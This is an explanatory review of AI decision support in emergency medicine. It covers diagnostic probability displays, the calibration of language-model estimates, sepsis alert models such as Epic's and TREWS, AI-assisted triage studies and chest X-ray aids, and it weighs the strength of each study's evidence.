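change in expected survival = 0.15 × P(embolism) − 0.40 × P(dissection) − 0.02 × P(other)

The next table keeps other causes at 30% and raises the probability of dissection.

| Embolism | Dissection | Expected survival with the drug | Expected survival without it | Better choice |
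|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 5% | 84.2% | 77.0% | Give it |
| 60% | 10% | 80.9% | 76.5% | Give it |
| 52% | 18% | 75.7% | 75.7% | Equal |
| 45% | 25% | 71.2% | 75.0% | Withhold it |
| 36% | 34% | 65.3% | 74.1% | Withhold it |

Withholding the drug becomes the better choice once the probability of dissection passes 18%, but embolism remains the most likely diagnosis until that probability reaches 35%. Between those points, a screen that showed only "pulmonary embolism" would correctly name the most likely diagnosis but lead the doctor towards the wrong treatment. At 25%, giving the drug would cause about four more deaths per 100 such patients than withholding it.

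Even if the screen shows the probability of embolism, the doctor also needs to see the probability of the diagnosis that would make the treatment dangerous, in this case dissection. If embolism is at 60%, the drug is the better choice when dissection is at 10% and other causes are at 30%, but not when dissection is at 25% and other causes are at 15%.

The 18% figure is also inexact because it depends on the assumed survival rates. If 35% of patients with a dissection survived the drug instead of 20%, the choice would change at about 25%. If the drug raised survival in embolism only to 80%, the choice would change at about 13%. Disability matters too, since a patient may survive with severe brain damage. A model can include disability, but someone has to decide how bad each outcome is.

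The same arithmetic can help a doctor decide whether to wait for a scan. When the probability of dissection is 18%, expected survival is 75.7% whether or not she gives the drug. If a perfect scan revealed the cause instantly, she would give the drug only for embolism, and expected survival would rise to 83.5%. Waiting for the scan is therefore worthwhile unless the delay would cause about eight or more deaths per 100 such patients.

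### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

These calculations depend on calibration. If the software gives 100 patients a 10% probability of dissection, about 10 of them should have one. If 20 do, and other causes stay at 30%, the doctor will give the drug when she should withhold it.

A common measure of calibration can miss this error. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a preprint on how language models use clinical evidence, calculates expected calibration error by sorting cases into ten groups by the model's confidence in its leading diagnosis. It then compares that confidence with how often that diagnosis was right. A model could score perfectly on this measure and still badly underestimate the probability of dissection whenever dissection is not its leading diagnosis.

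The preprint also uses the Brier score, which adds up the squared error for every diagnosis on the list, so lower is better. Estimates of 60% for embolism, 10% for dissection and 30% for other causes score 0.26 if the man has an embolism and 1.26 if he has a dissection. Developers can also check separately whether the estimates for each dangerous diagnosis are calibrated, although this takes many cases when the diagnosis is rare.

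These checks are needed even when a model rates one diagnosis far above the others. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) points out that such a lead does not show that the diagnosis is correct.

Researchers get probabilities from language models in different ways. *From Hindsight to Foresight* asks the model to divide probability among a fixed list of diagnoses, while *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* calculates them from how likely the model is to write each diagnosis as its answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) combines prior beliefs with simulated evidence for each diagnosis. None of these methods guarantees calibration. *From Hindsight to Foresight* also checks whether the numbers stay the same when researchers repeat the question, reword it or reorder the list. In an emergency, a change from 10% to 20% caused by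 the order of the list could reverse the man's treatment.

A probability of 50% can mean that the patient's findings fit two diagnoses equally well, or that the estimate itself is unreliable because the model has learned little about such patients. In the first case, a test that separates the diagnoses would help, while in the second the doctor should give the estimate less weight. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) argues that uncertainty about one person's risk is usually much larger than evaluations suggest, because they tend to count only the uncertainty from limited sample size. The estimate also depends on how developers built the model and which population they used, and larger datasets alone do not remove the uncertainty from these choices.

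### New findings and missing diagnoses

The estimates should change as findings arrive. Suppose the doctor starts at 60% for embolism, 10% for dissection and 30% for other causes, then finds a much weaker pulse in one of the man's arms. If that finding is four times as likely in dissection as in the other conditions, she multiplies dissection's share by four and rescales the total to 100%. Embolism falls to 46%, dissection rises to 31% and other causes fall to 23%. Embolism is still the leading diagnosis, but the drug now lowers expected survival by nearly six points, when before it raised it by more than four. A screen that updates only when the leading diagnosis changes would not show that the drug has become harmful on average.

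*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that language models do not reliably adjust their judgement as the evidence about a patient changes. A model can also become more confident without becoming more accurate, so *From Hindsight to Foresight* measures separately whether a model's probabilities become more concentrated and whether the correct diagnosis becomes more probable.

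Probabilities from separate models may total more than 100%. One tool could give embolism 60%, another dissection 35%, and a third heart attack 30%, for a total of 125%. This can be legitimate when conditions occur together, since a dissection can cause a heart attack. But if the screen presents them as competing explanations, the total makes no sense. Rescaling the figures to total 100% gives 48%, 28% and 24%, but this assumes that there is no fourth explanation.

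Leaving out a diagnosis can do more damage. Suppose the true probabilities are 45% for embolism, 25% for dissection and 30% for other causes, but the software omits dissection. If it spreads the missing 25% in proportion, it will show embolism at 60% and other causes at 40%. The drug will appear to save about eight extra lives per 100 patients, when it would cause about four extra deaths. The prompt in *From Hindsight to Foresight* includes an "other" category, to which the model can assign the missing probability. But a doctor cannot tell from "other" that one of the unlisted conditions makes the drug dangerous.

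### When signs and symptoms disagree

Estimates may be hardest to interpret for patients who seem well but have worrying measurements. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, built a test from intensive care records of patients who were calm and reported no pain, although their blood pressure had been dangerously low for more than five minutes in the past hour. Models had to predict whether each patient's organ function would get markedly worse in the next 12 hours, as it did in half of the 1,000 cases.

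The CARE system divides the work between two language models to protect privacy. GPT-5 writes general guidance on judging risk without seeing any of the patient's measurements. A model inside the hospital requests the measurements it needs, revises the patient's risk category and makes the final prediction. In this table, balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, and guessing would score 50%.

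| Method | Worsening cases identified | Other cases identified | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS alone | 20% | 83% | 52% |
| Qwen alone | 38% | 60% | 49% |
| LLaDA alone | 94% | 7% | 50% |
| Most confident of the three after debate | 34% | 66% | 50% |
| CARE with GPT-OSS | 52% | 57% | 55% |
| Random forest | 55% | 67% | 61% |

On their own, the models mostly leaned towards one answer. GPT-OSS missed four out of five patients who got worse, while LLaDA predicted deterioration for almost everyone. Choosing the most confident model after a debate was no better than guessing, so the models' stated confidence was of little use to a clinician here.

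CARE made more balanced predictions, but its three-point lead over GPT-OSS alone may be due to chance. With Qwen or LLaDA in place of GPT-OSS, CARE was also no better than guessing. A random forest, a much simpler method that combines many decision trees, did better than all of them, but it learned from 400 labelled cases, while the language models had none.

Even in 200 cases where signs and symptoms were both worrying, GPT-OSS alone scored only 52% and CARE 57%, so the results do not show that disagreement between the two caused the failures. Predicting the next 12 hours from 22 measurements and observations may simply be difficult. CARE took a median of 53 seconds per case, which is fast enough for a 12-hour forecast but not for most decisions in a resuscitation.

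These results favour displaying the conflicting signs themselves, such as "calm, no pain, blood pressure low for 12 minutes". A clinician can act on those immediately, whereas an estimate that the patient is stable may hide the reason to worry. Liu and colleagues did not test displays on clinicians.

### Choosing a treatment for stroke

The better results for stroke come from a narrower task. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could choose among four options: a clot-dissolving drug, a procedure to remove the clot, standard medical treatment, or a finding that the patient had not had an acute ischaemic stroke (one caused by a blocked artery). One agent summarised the case, a second worked through four steps based on guidelines, and a third limited the answer to those four options.

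The framework raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, the best model, from 68.5% to 83.0% across the pooled cases. Most of the benefit seems to have come from structure. Asking the models to reason through the four steps improved treatment accuracy by about six percentage points over asking them directly, limiting the options added about four, and the summary added less than one. However, a fixed list of options made the models about five points less accurate at classifying the cause of the stroke.

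Errors were still common, although the framework reduced the average share of cases with invented information across models from 33.6% to 20.6%, and the share with omissions from 38.5% to 24.5%. With DeepSeek-R1, the rates were 10.9% and 14.7%. In stroke, leaving out that a patient takes a blood thinner, or when symptoms began, could make a clot-dissolving drug look safe when it isn't.

Yan and colleagues then gave 12 physicians the cases of 161 recent patients and randomized which cases came with the model's advice. Physicians chose the reference treatment in 73.1% of cases without advice and 88.6% with it. Junior non-specialists gained the most, rising from 60.0% to 84.6%.

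This is a large improvement, but it is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.27 to 3.60, and says that only one physician assessed each case. With 161 decisions, a rough calculation gives an interval from about 1.2 to 6.7. The published interval would fit around 2,000 decisions, which is close to the total if all 12 physicians had assessed every case. The advice probably helped, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

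The reference treatment was the hospital team's final decision, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with specialists, not whether patients did better. About 70% of the patients received standard medical treatment, so someone who always chose it would have scored almost as well as the unaided physicians. Of the 161 patients, 159 had an ischaemic stroke. The study excluded patients with incomplete information or another urgent condition, for whom comparing several scenarios matters most. It also took place outside live emergency care and did not measure how long decisions took.

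### How clinicians read the numbers

Even well-calibrated estimates don't help clinicians who misread them. In *Presentation of Diagnostic Information to Doctors May Change Their Interpretation*, an online randomised trial, doctors interpreted a test result and chose between treatment, a biopsy and no treatment. Of the 255 doctors who saw only text, 30 (12%) correctly estimated the probability of disease after the test. Across the trial, doctors' choices still varied with their estimates. Those who chose to treat put the probability at 81% on average, compared with 71% for those who chose a biopsy and 54% for those who chose no treatment.

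A graph that showed how the test changed the probability made doctors more likely to treat (odds ratio 1.49, 95% CI 1.02 to 2.16). A tree diagram that showed counts of patients (natural frequencies) had a similar effect (1.43, 0.98 to 2.08), but this result could be due to chance. The graph's effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for doctors' probability estimates, which suggests that the graph changed decisions by changing those estimates.

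Suppose 10% of patients like the man who collapsed have a dissection, and a chest X-ray is abnormal in 80% of people with a dissection and 10% of people without one. Most people find it hard to combine these percentages, but natural frequencies, which express them as counts, make this simple. Of 100 such patients, ten have a dissection, and eight of those ten have an abnormal X-ray. Nine of the other 90 also have an abnormal X-ray. So eight of the 17 patients with an abnormal X-ray have a dissection, or just under half.

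The systematic review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* found five studies in which health professionals estimated probabilities more accurately when given natural frequencies. In an experiment by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, described in *Communicating study results to our patients*, one of 24 physicians answered correctly from probabilities, compared with 16 of 24 from natural frequencies. Clinical experience does not seem to remove the difficulty. One study in the review found that 29% of newly qualified doctors were accurate, compared with 15% of more experienced ones, and two others found no effect of experience. These studies mostly tested whether clinicians could calculate a probability from test results. If software has already done the calculation, showing "47 in 100" instead of "47%" may help much less.

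The wording of a treatment's benefit can affect whether people would take it, even when no calculation is needed. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better* describes a survey that asked general practitioners about a drug to prevent death from heart disease. When told that the drug cut the risk by 50%, 68% said they would take it. Only 18% said so when the same benefit was described as raising the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%.

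A similar problem affects the invented figures for the man who collapsed. The drug saves 15 lives per 100 patients with embolism and causes 40 more deaths per 100 with dissection, but saying that it halves the risk of death from embolism and doubles it for dissection makes the benefit and harm sound equal. Reporting survival rates with and without the drug makes the difference clear.

None of these experiments on wording and format tested emergency staff under time pressure. The closest evidence comes from the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, in which a list of options did little to improve decisions. Six participants, five of whom saw such lists, described confusion or discomfort when the options diverged, and one found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The experiment shows that adding options can add work without improving decisions,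 but the estimates were poor for these cases, so it does not show what effect a good set would have.

There is even less evidence on words and ranges. The trauma experiment did not test risk levels separately from recommendations. Words such as "medium risk" can cover both a 10% and a 20% chance of dissection, a difference that can decide the treatment. A range such as "10% to 25%" conveys uncertainty more honestly than a single number, but it can include values on both sides of the treatment threshold. The doctor might then order a scan, or she might pick the end of the range that fits what she already believes. The experiments described here did not test which she would do.

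### Simulating what could happen next

Sokol and colleagues propose that software go beyond a fixed set of estimates and support mental simulation, in which a doctor imagines a course of action and works through its likely consequences. She could ask what would happen if she gave the drug now, or if she waited and the scan showed a dissection. When a test result is missing, the software would show how the patient's condition might develop under each possible result and how likely each path is, rather than guess the result.

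This resembles what experienced clinicians already do when they check whether a plan would work, and it could help them prepare for complications. Sokol and colleagues also suggest that it would encourage decisions that work in the largest number of scenarios. That rule is poor unless it accounts for probability and harm. In the invented case, withholding the drug is better for two of the three causes. But if the probability of embolism is 65% and that of dissection is 5%, giving the drug would save about seven more lives per 100 patients.

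There is little evidence for the proposal so far. Sokol and colleagues argue for it but do not test it. The think-aloud study by Sivaraman and colleagues included a similar prototype for sepsis. Physicians selected a treatment plan and saw the patient's risk of needing a second-line drug under that plan and how often similar patients had received it. Whether this improved their decisions is unknown. Interactive estimates may also mislead physicians about causation. If the risk falls when a physician selects a different plan, she will naturally conclude that the plan lowers it, even if the risk is lower only because doctors chose that plan for healthier patients.

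*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a related tool, AICare, with 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics. AICare shows how a patient's predicted risk changes over time and lets clinicians inspect the data behind the prediction. It reduced their mental workload. Junior clinicians used it to structure their analysis, while experts looked for faults in its reasoning. This suggests that clinicians will explore changing estimates when they have time, but a doctor in a resuscitation may not have time to test even one alternative. Software could run the simulations in the background and show only a result that would change the treatment.

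### Rules for the display

In this table, "moderate" means experiments with clinicians support the rule, though not in emergencies. "Weak" means the support is indirect evidence or a single relevant study, and "argument only" means the support is reasoning alone.

| Rule | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Use counts of patients when clinicians must interpret a test result | Moderate | Five studies in a systematic review found better estimates |
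| Give survival with and without treatment, not just the relative change in risk | Moderate | General practitioners responded very differently to the same benefit |
| Flag treatment estimates in complex cases as less reliable | Weak | The sepsis model did worse in some complex cases |
| Keep the number of options small | Weak | Several options did not help physicians in the sepsis experiment |
| Show any plausible diagnosis that would make the treatment dangerous | Argument only | The better treatment can change while the leading diagnosis stays the same |
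| Say whether a number is a diagnosis, a forecast under usual care or a treatment effect | Argument only | The numbers answer different questions |
| Include "other causes", and make competing diagnoses add up to 100% | Argument only | A missing diagnosis inflates the others |
| Show a range when it crosses the treatment threshold | Argument only | A single number hides that the choice is uncertain |
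| Point out when a new finding changes the better treatment | Argument only | A stable leading diagnosis can hide the change |

Following every rule at once could fill the screen with numbers. For the man who collapsed, two lines might be enough: "Embolism 45 in 100, dissection 25 in 100, other causes 30 in 100" and "Clot-dissolving drug: expected survival 71 in 100 with it, 75 in 100 without". A doctor could read them in a few seconds, but only a timed experiment with emergency clinicians could show whether she would make a better decision.

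## Alerts, triage scores and image flags in routine use

Alerts, triage scores and image flags are meant for patients who, unlike the man who collapsed with chest pain, may not yet have a doctor's full attention, such as someone in the waiting room whose infection is becoming dangerous. Hospitals have used these tools for years, so there is more evidence about them than about scenario estimates. But much of that evidence is about the tools' accuracy rather than whether patients did better.

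### From a score to an interruption

A model recalculates each patient's risk score as new readings arrive. When the score crosses a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts a nurse or doctor, who examines the patient, orders tests or dismisses the alert. The patient benefits only if the alert leads to care they would not otherwise have received in time.

Two numbers describe how a model performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without it who do not. Suppose that 1,000 patients pass through a department, 2% of them have a dangerous condition, and the alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

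| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 16 out of 114, or about 14%. Six of every seven alerts are false, even though the model classifies about 90% of patients correctly. This happens because patients without the condition outnumber those with it by 49 to one. If 10% of patients had the condition, the same model would produce 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so 47% of its alerts would be correct.

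Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts after many false ones. It is partly reasonable, since a nurse who has checked six patients and found nothing has evidence that the alert is often wrong. But it makes a model's sensitivity overstate how many patients the model helps. If a model correctly flags 16 of 20 patients with a condition, but staff respond to only half of the alerts and cannot tell which are true, they will reach about eight of the 20.

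Suppose the hospital raises the threshold, which lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 96%. The model now produces 12 true alerts and 39 false ones, so 24% of its alerts are correct. If staff respond to 90% of alerts, they will reach about 11 of the 12 correctly flagged patients. A less sensitive alert can therefore help more people, provided that staff are more attentive to it.

Some true alerts are also useless because the doctor has already recognised the condition. If that were true for ten of the 16 patients with true alerts, only six of the original 114 alerts (about 5%) would identify a case the doctor had missed.

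### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an obvious target for alerts because its early signs are easy to mistake for those of milder illness, and delaying treatment is dangerous. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality.

The electronic health records supplier Epic Systems released its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, sensitivity was 33%, specificity was 83% and the positive predictive value was 12%. The model missed two out of three patients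 with sepsis, and about seven out of eight of those it flagged did not have it.

Epic's results differed from these partly because each side defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered an imprecise guide to when sepsis begins. The timing matters because an alert has to arrive before sepsis begins to be of much use.

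The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so a model can look accurate by detecting that suspicion. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases overall, but in only 63% with data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53% with data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. If these figures measure how well the model ranked patients, as the AUC does, 53% is barely better than guessing.

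The same paper reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. It attributes the low rate to workload, alert fatigue and the model's mistakes. Some staff may have checked the patient without acknowledging the alert, but a figure this low suggests that staff had come to ignore most alerts.

Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, worse than guessing, to 0.83. Good results at one hospital therefore gave little assurance that the model would work at another.

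### What the TREWS studies can show

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a much better reputation. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a 285-bed hospital where TREWS replaced a simple alert that popped up whenever a patient met two criteria for widespread inflammation and one for organ dysfunction.

The main evidence for TREWS is a 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues. It covered more than 590,000 patient encounters, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that 6,877 of these patients, at five hospitals, met the criteria for sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% CI 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures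 imply adjusted mortality of about 14.3%, compared with about 17.6%.

The alerts may not have caused this large apparent benefit. The study compared patients whose clinicians responded promptly with patients whose clinicians did not, without randomizing the speed of response. Clinicians may have responded faster when sepsis was obvious, and patients with obvious sepsis may have been easier to treat.

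Suppose that 1,000 patients have obvious sepsis, of whom 10% die, and another 1,000 have sepsis along with an illness that confuses the picture, of whom 20% die. Clinicians respond promptly to 80% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones, and the speed of response makes no difference to survival. Mortality will be 13.3% among patients with a prompt response and 17.5% among the others. That gap is larger than the one in the TREWS study, even though the alerts in this example prevented no deaths.

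Adams and colleagues adjusted for recorded differences between patients, but the records may not show how confusing a patient's condition looked or how busy the ward was. The error could also be in the opposite direction, as with the drug for low blood pressure, if clinicians acted fastest for the sickest patients.

Even if prompt treatment did save lives, the alerts may not be why it was prompt, because a nurse who confirms an alert within minutes may be the kind who would have noticed the patient anyway. To learn what TREWS adds, researchers would need to compare similar patients treated with and without it. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* credits TREWS with getting antibiotics to patients 1.85 hours sooner, but that figure has the same weakness if it also comes from comparing prompt responses with slow ones.

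*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* suggests that TREWS did better than Epic's model largely because nurses and intensive care doctors helped to design it. This may be true, but the paper acknowledges that the systems also differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis and the support they had from hospitals. In addition, the Epic study measured the model's accuracy, while the TREWS study measured what happened after staff responded. The systems differ less in accuracy than their reputations suggest. *Transforming sepsis management* reports a positive predictive value of about 27% for TREWS, so nearly three out of four of its alerts were also false.

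### Newer sepsis alerts

Randomised evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a systematic review, found that only three of 11 studies of emergency department alerts looked beyond accuracy to care or outcomes. One, a single-centre trial in Thailand, randomly assigned groups of patients to care with or without a machine learning alert. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% without it. By three hours, the gap had narrowed to about 5.5 percentage points. The trial is better evidence than the TREWS comparison that an alert can speed up treatment, but faster antibiotics do not establish that more patients survived.

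Epic released a second version of its model in 2022. It uses a different method that combines many decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the new version caught 60% of sepsis cases:

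| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold (out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Median warning before sepsis criteria were met | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
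| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, it was still fairly accurate, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90. This result answers one of the most serious criticisms of the original.

Most alerts were still false. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a lower positive predictive value than Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds also differed so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. A score of 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan but not at the other three hospitals.

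The two rows about false alerts look inconsistent because they count different things. The positive predictive value counts each visit with an alert once, and is the share of those visits in which the patient developed sepsis at any point. The row below counts every score above the threshold, and the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so one patient can set off dozens of alerts. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which Wong and colleagues found would greatly reduce their number, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

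The last row matters most for emergencies. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of a patient's evaluation if there is no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, because the model had no reliable score for them. If those patients count as missed, the share of sepsis cases the model caught falls from 60% to about 42% in Michigan and 54% at Emory.

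The validation may have overstated the model's accuracy. It counted sepsis only when clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the alerts were live at the time, so an alert could have prompted the orders that later counted it as correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. The study did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

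Some hospitals try to protect doctors from false alerts by having someone else check alerts first. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) describes Sepsis Watch, in which a rapid response nurse reviews the model's output before involving the treating doctors. The paper also suggests varying the kind of notification with the level of risk, and suppressing alerts while a team is already resuscitating the patient.

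Another programme, Telesepsis, combined automated monitoring with nurse navigators and remote consultations in five emergency departments. The share of patients who received every step in a standard set of sepsis treatments rose from 68.4% to 78.3%. The nurse navigators may account for much of this improvement, since the hospitals introduced all three measures together. Critics of the standard argue that it encourages unnecessary antibiotics and fluids, so a higher score does not always mean better care.

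A false alert is less of a burden when a nurse can dismiss it after a quick look at the chart, but a small hospital at night may have nobody to spare for this. More accurate models would help, though progress so far is modest. *Transforming sepsis management* reports that COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model to a sepsis predictor, had a positive predictive value of 32% to 36% in an early pilot, meaning that about two out of three alerts were false.

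### AI-informed triage

A triage score interrupts less than an alert because the nurse has to choose an urgency level anyway. The largest study of such a tool in routine use, by R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues, compared the six months before and after the tool was introduced at three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. The study covered 176,648 patients, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025).

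*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool uses a patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, medical problems and way of arriving to predict the probabilities of critical care (which includes death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. If the probability of critical care or surgery is high enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2, the most urgent. Otherwise, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with reasons in plain language, and can choose a different level.

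After the tool arrived, nurses placed many more patients in the least urgent groups:

| Urgency | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High (levels 1–2) | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Middle (level 3) | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Low (levels 4–5) | 23.9% | 35.4% |

According to Jikguard, nurses also became better at identifying patients who later needed critical care, even though they rated fewer patients as highly urgent. This is encouraging because a lower threshold would have caught more sick patients only by adding false alarms. The median stay in the department fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and after adjustment Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 minutes of this drop to the tool. Critically ill patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner.

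These gains may not all come from the tool. The departments introduced it at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, when emergency care was changing for many other reasons, and a before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the tool's effects from those of the other changes. The study also did not follow patients after they left the department, so it does not show whether fewer died. Levin works for Danaher Diagnostics, part of the corporate group that sells the tool.

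Taylor and colleagues also looked at how often individual nurses agreed with the tool. Nurses who often agreed with it generally did better than the AI alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse. They point out that the nurses who often agreed may simply have been better at triage, so the result may not mean that nurses should follow the tool more.

As a simplified example, suppose a tool sorts patients into urgent and non-urgent and is right 80% of the time. A nurse who never looks at the screen and is right 90% of the time will still agree with the tool in 74% of cases, if her mistakes are unrelated to the tool's. Under the same conditions, a nurse who is right 60% of the time will agree in 56%. Nurses' rates of agreement can therefore differ because of their skill at triage, even if none of them used the advice.

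A study at seven Mount Sinai hospitals in New York compared nurses with a model at predicting whether emergency patients would be admitted. More than 500 nurses took part, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*. In 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 85.4% for the model, epocrates reports. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve on the model alone. However, predicting admission mostly helps a hospital find beds. A nurse who adds little to that forecast may still save a patient's life by noticing that the patient is turning grey.

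A 2026 systematic review of 27 digital triage studies suggests that better detection usually comes with more false escalations. Yesil (2026) summarises the review's estimates in *AI Triage Catches Deterioration But Triggers False Alarms*. Per 10,000 emergency visits, AI could prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness but would wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. At those rates, a department that sees 200 patients a day would catch one more critically ill patient every one to four days and make about one or two extra false escalations a day.

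Many departments would probably accept that exchange if a false escalation takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, but it looks worse if each one fills the last resuscitation bay. The estimates come from modelling, not from patient counts in departments that used the tools, and results varied greatly between studies. The estimates do not necessarily contradict Taylor's results. If nurses had been rating many patients as more urgent than they were, a tool could correct those ratings and also catch more sick patients.

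*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) reports a far larger benefit. Boğa randomised 18,000 adults at a busy emergency department to AI-supported triage or one of two standard systems. Patients triaged with AI support had much lower odds of dying in the department than those triaged with the Manchester Triage System (odds ratio 0.39, 95% CI 0.32 to 0.47).

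Randomisation is a strength, but this result is hard to believe. An interval that narrow requires many deaths, by a rough calculation about 380 among the 6,000 patients in the Manchester group, or around 6%. At the four health systems in the Epic study, between 0.4% and 1.6% of patients died during their whole hospital stay. Triage mainly changes who is seen first, and it would be surprising if that alone prevented more than half of deaths. Other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on its result.

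### Chest X-ray aids

Emergency doctors often have to read chest X-rays themselves because a radiologist's report can take hours. The Medical Republic's *AI boosts emergency doctors' accuracy on chest x-rays* describes an Australian vignette study of software that can identify up to 124 findings. Two hundred emergency doctors each assessed 18 cases with and without it. With AI, diagnostic accuracy rose by 5.9% and the doctors' choices about what to do next improved by 3.2%, without a meaningful increase in reading time.

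Senior resident medical officers, who are still fairly junior doctors, gained the most. Their diagnostic accuracy rose by 11.8%, or about one fewer misdiagnosis for every nine patients. Across the whole group, management improved less than diagnosis, and a better diagnosis does not always change treatment. The study's funder has a partnership with the software's maker, Harrison.ai. The researchers call for tests in real departments.

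The motorcyclist's trauma leader had to rule out a pneumothorax, a dangerous build-up of trapped air. A large one is easy to see on an X-ray, but a small one may appear only as a thin line near the top of the lung. In the Turkish study *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) showed 231 emergency physicians 20 X-rays, half of them from patients with a pneumothorax. The physicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's marking, and then said whether they would order a CT scan.

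The share of cases in which physicians wanted a scan rose from 8.1% to 26.7% with the software, although Cırıl and colleagues had expected it to reduce the number of scans. Four out of five physicians still said afterwards that such software could reduce unnecessary scans.

| X-ray | Wanted CT before AI | Wanted CT after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small pneumothorax | 15.8% | 51.1% |
| Large pneumothorax | 2.2% | 30.0% |
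| No pneumothorax | 7.1% | 12.8% |

The benefit is most plausible for small pneumothoraces. Physicians initially answered "no pneumothorax" in 339 cases where there was a small one, and they ordered a scan in 211 of these after seeing the AI's marking. Cırıl and colleagues counted a case as captured if the physician either spotted it alone or ordered a scan afterwards, and the capture rate for small pneumothoraces rose from 54.8% to 85.0%. This rate can only go up, because a case still counted as captured if the physician abandoned a correct first answer. But physicians switched to a scan far less often when there was no pneumothorax (8.2% of cases), so the AI's marking clearly influenced them.

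General practitioners and recent graduates had the largest overall increases in scans, but capture of small cases improved by a similar amount across groups, at about 30 points for general practitioners, emergency medicine residents and specialists.

The extra scans for large cases are harder to justify. Physicians had identified about 93% of these without help, and delaying treatment for a confirmatory scan could be fatal in a patient whose blood pressure is falling.

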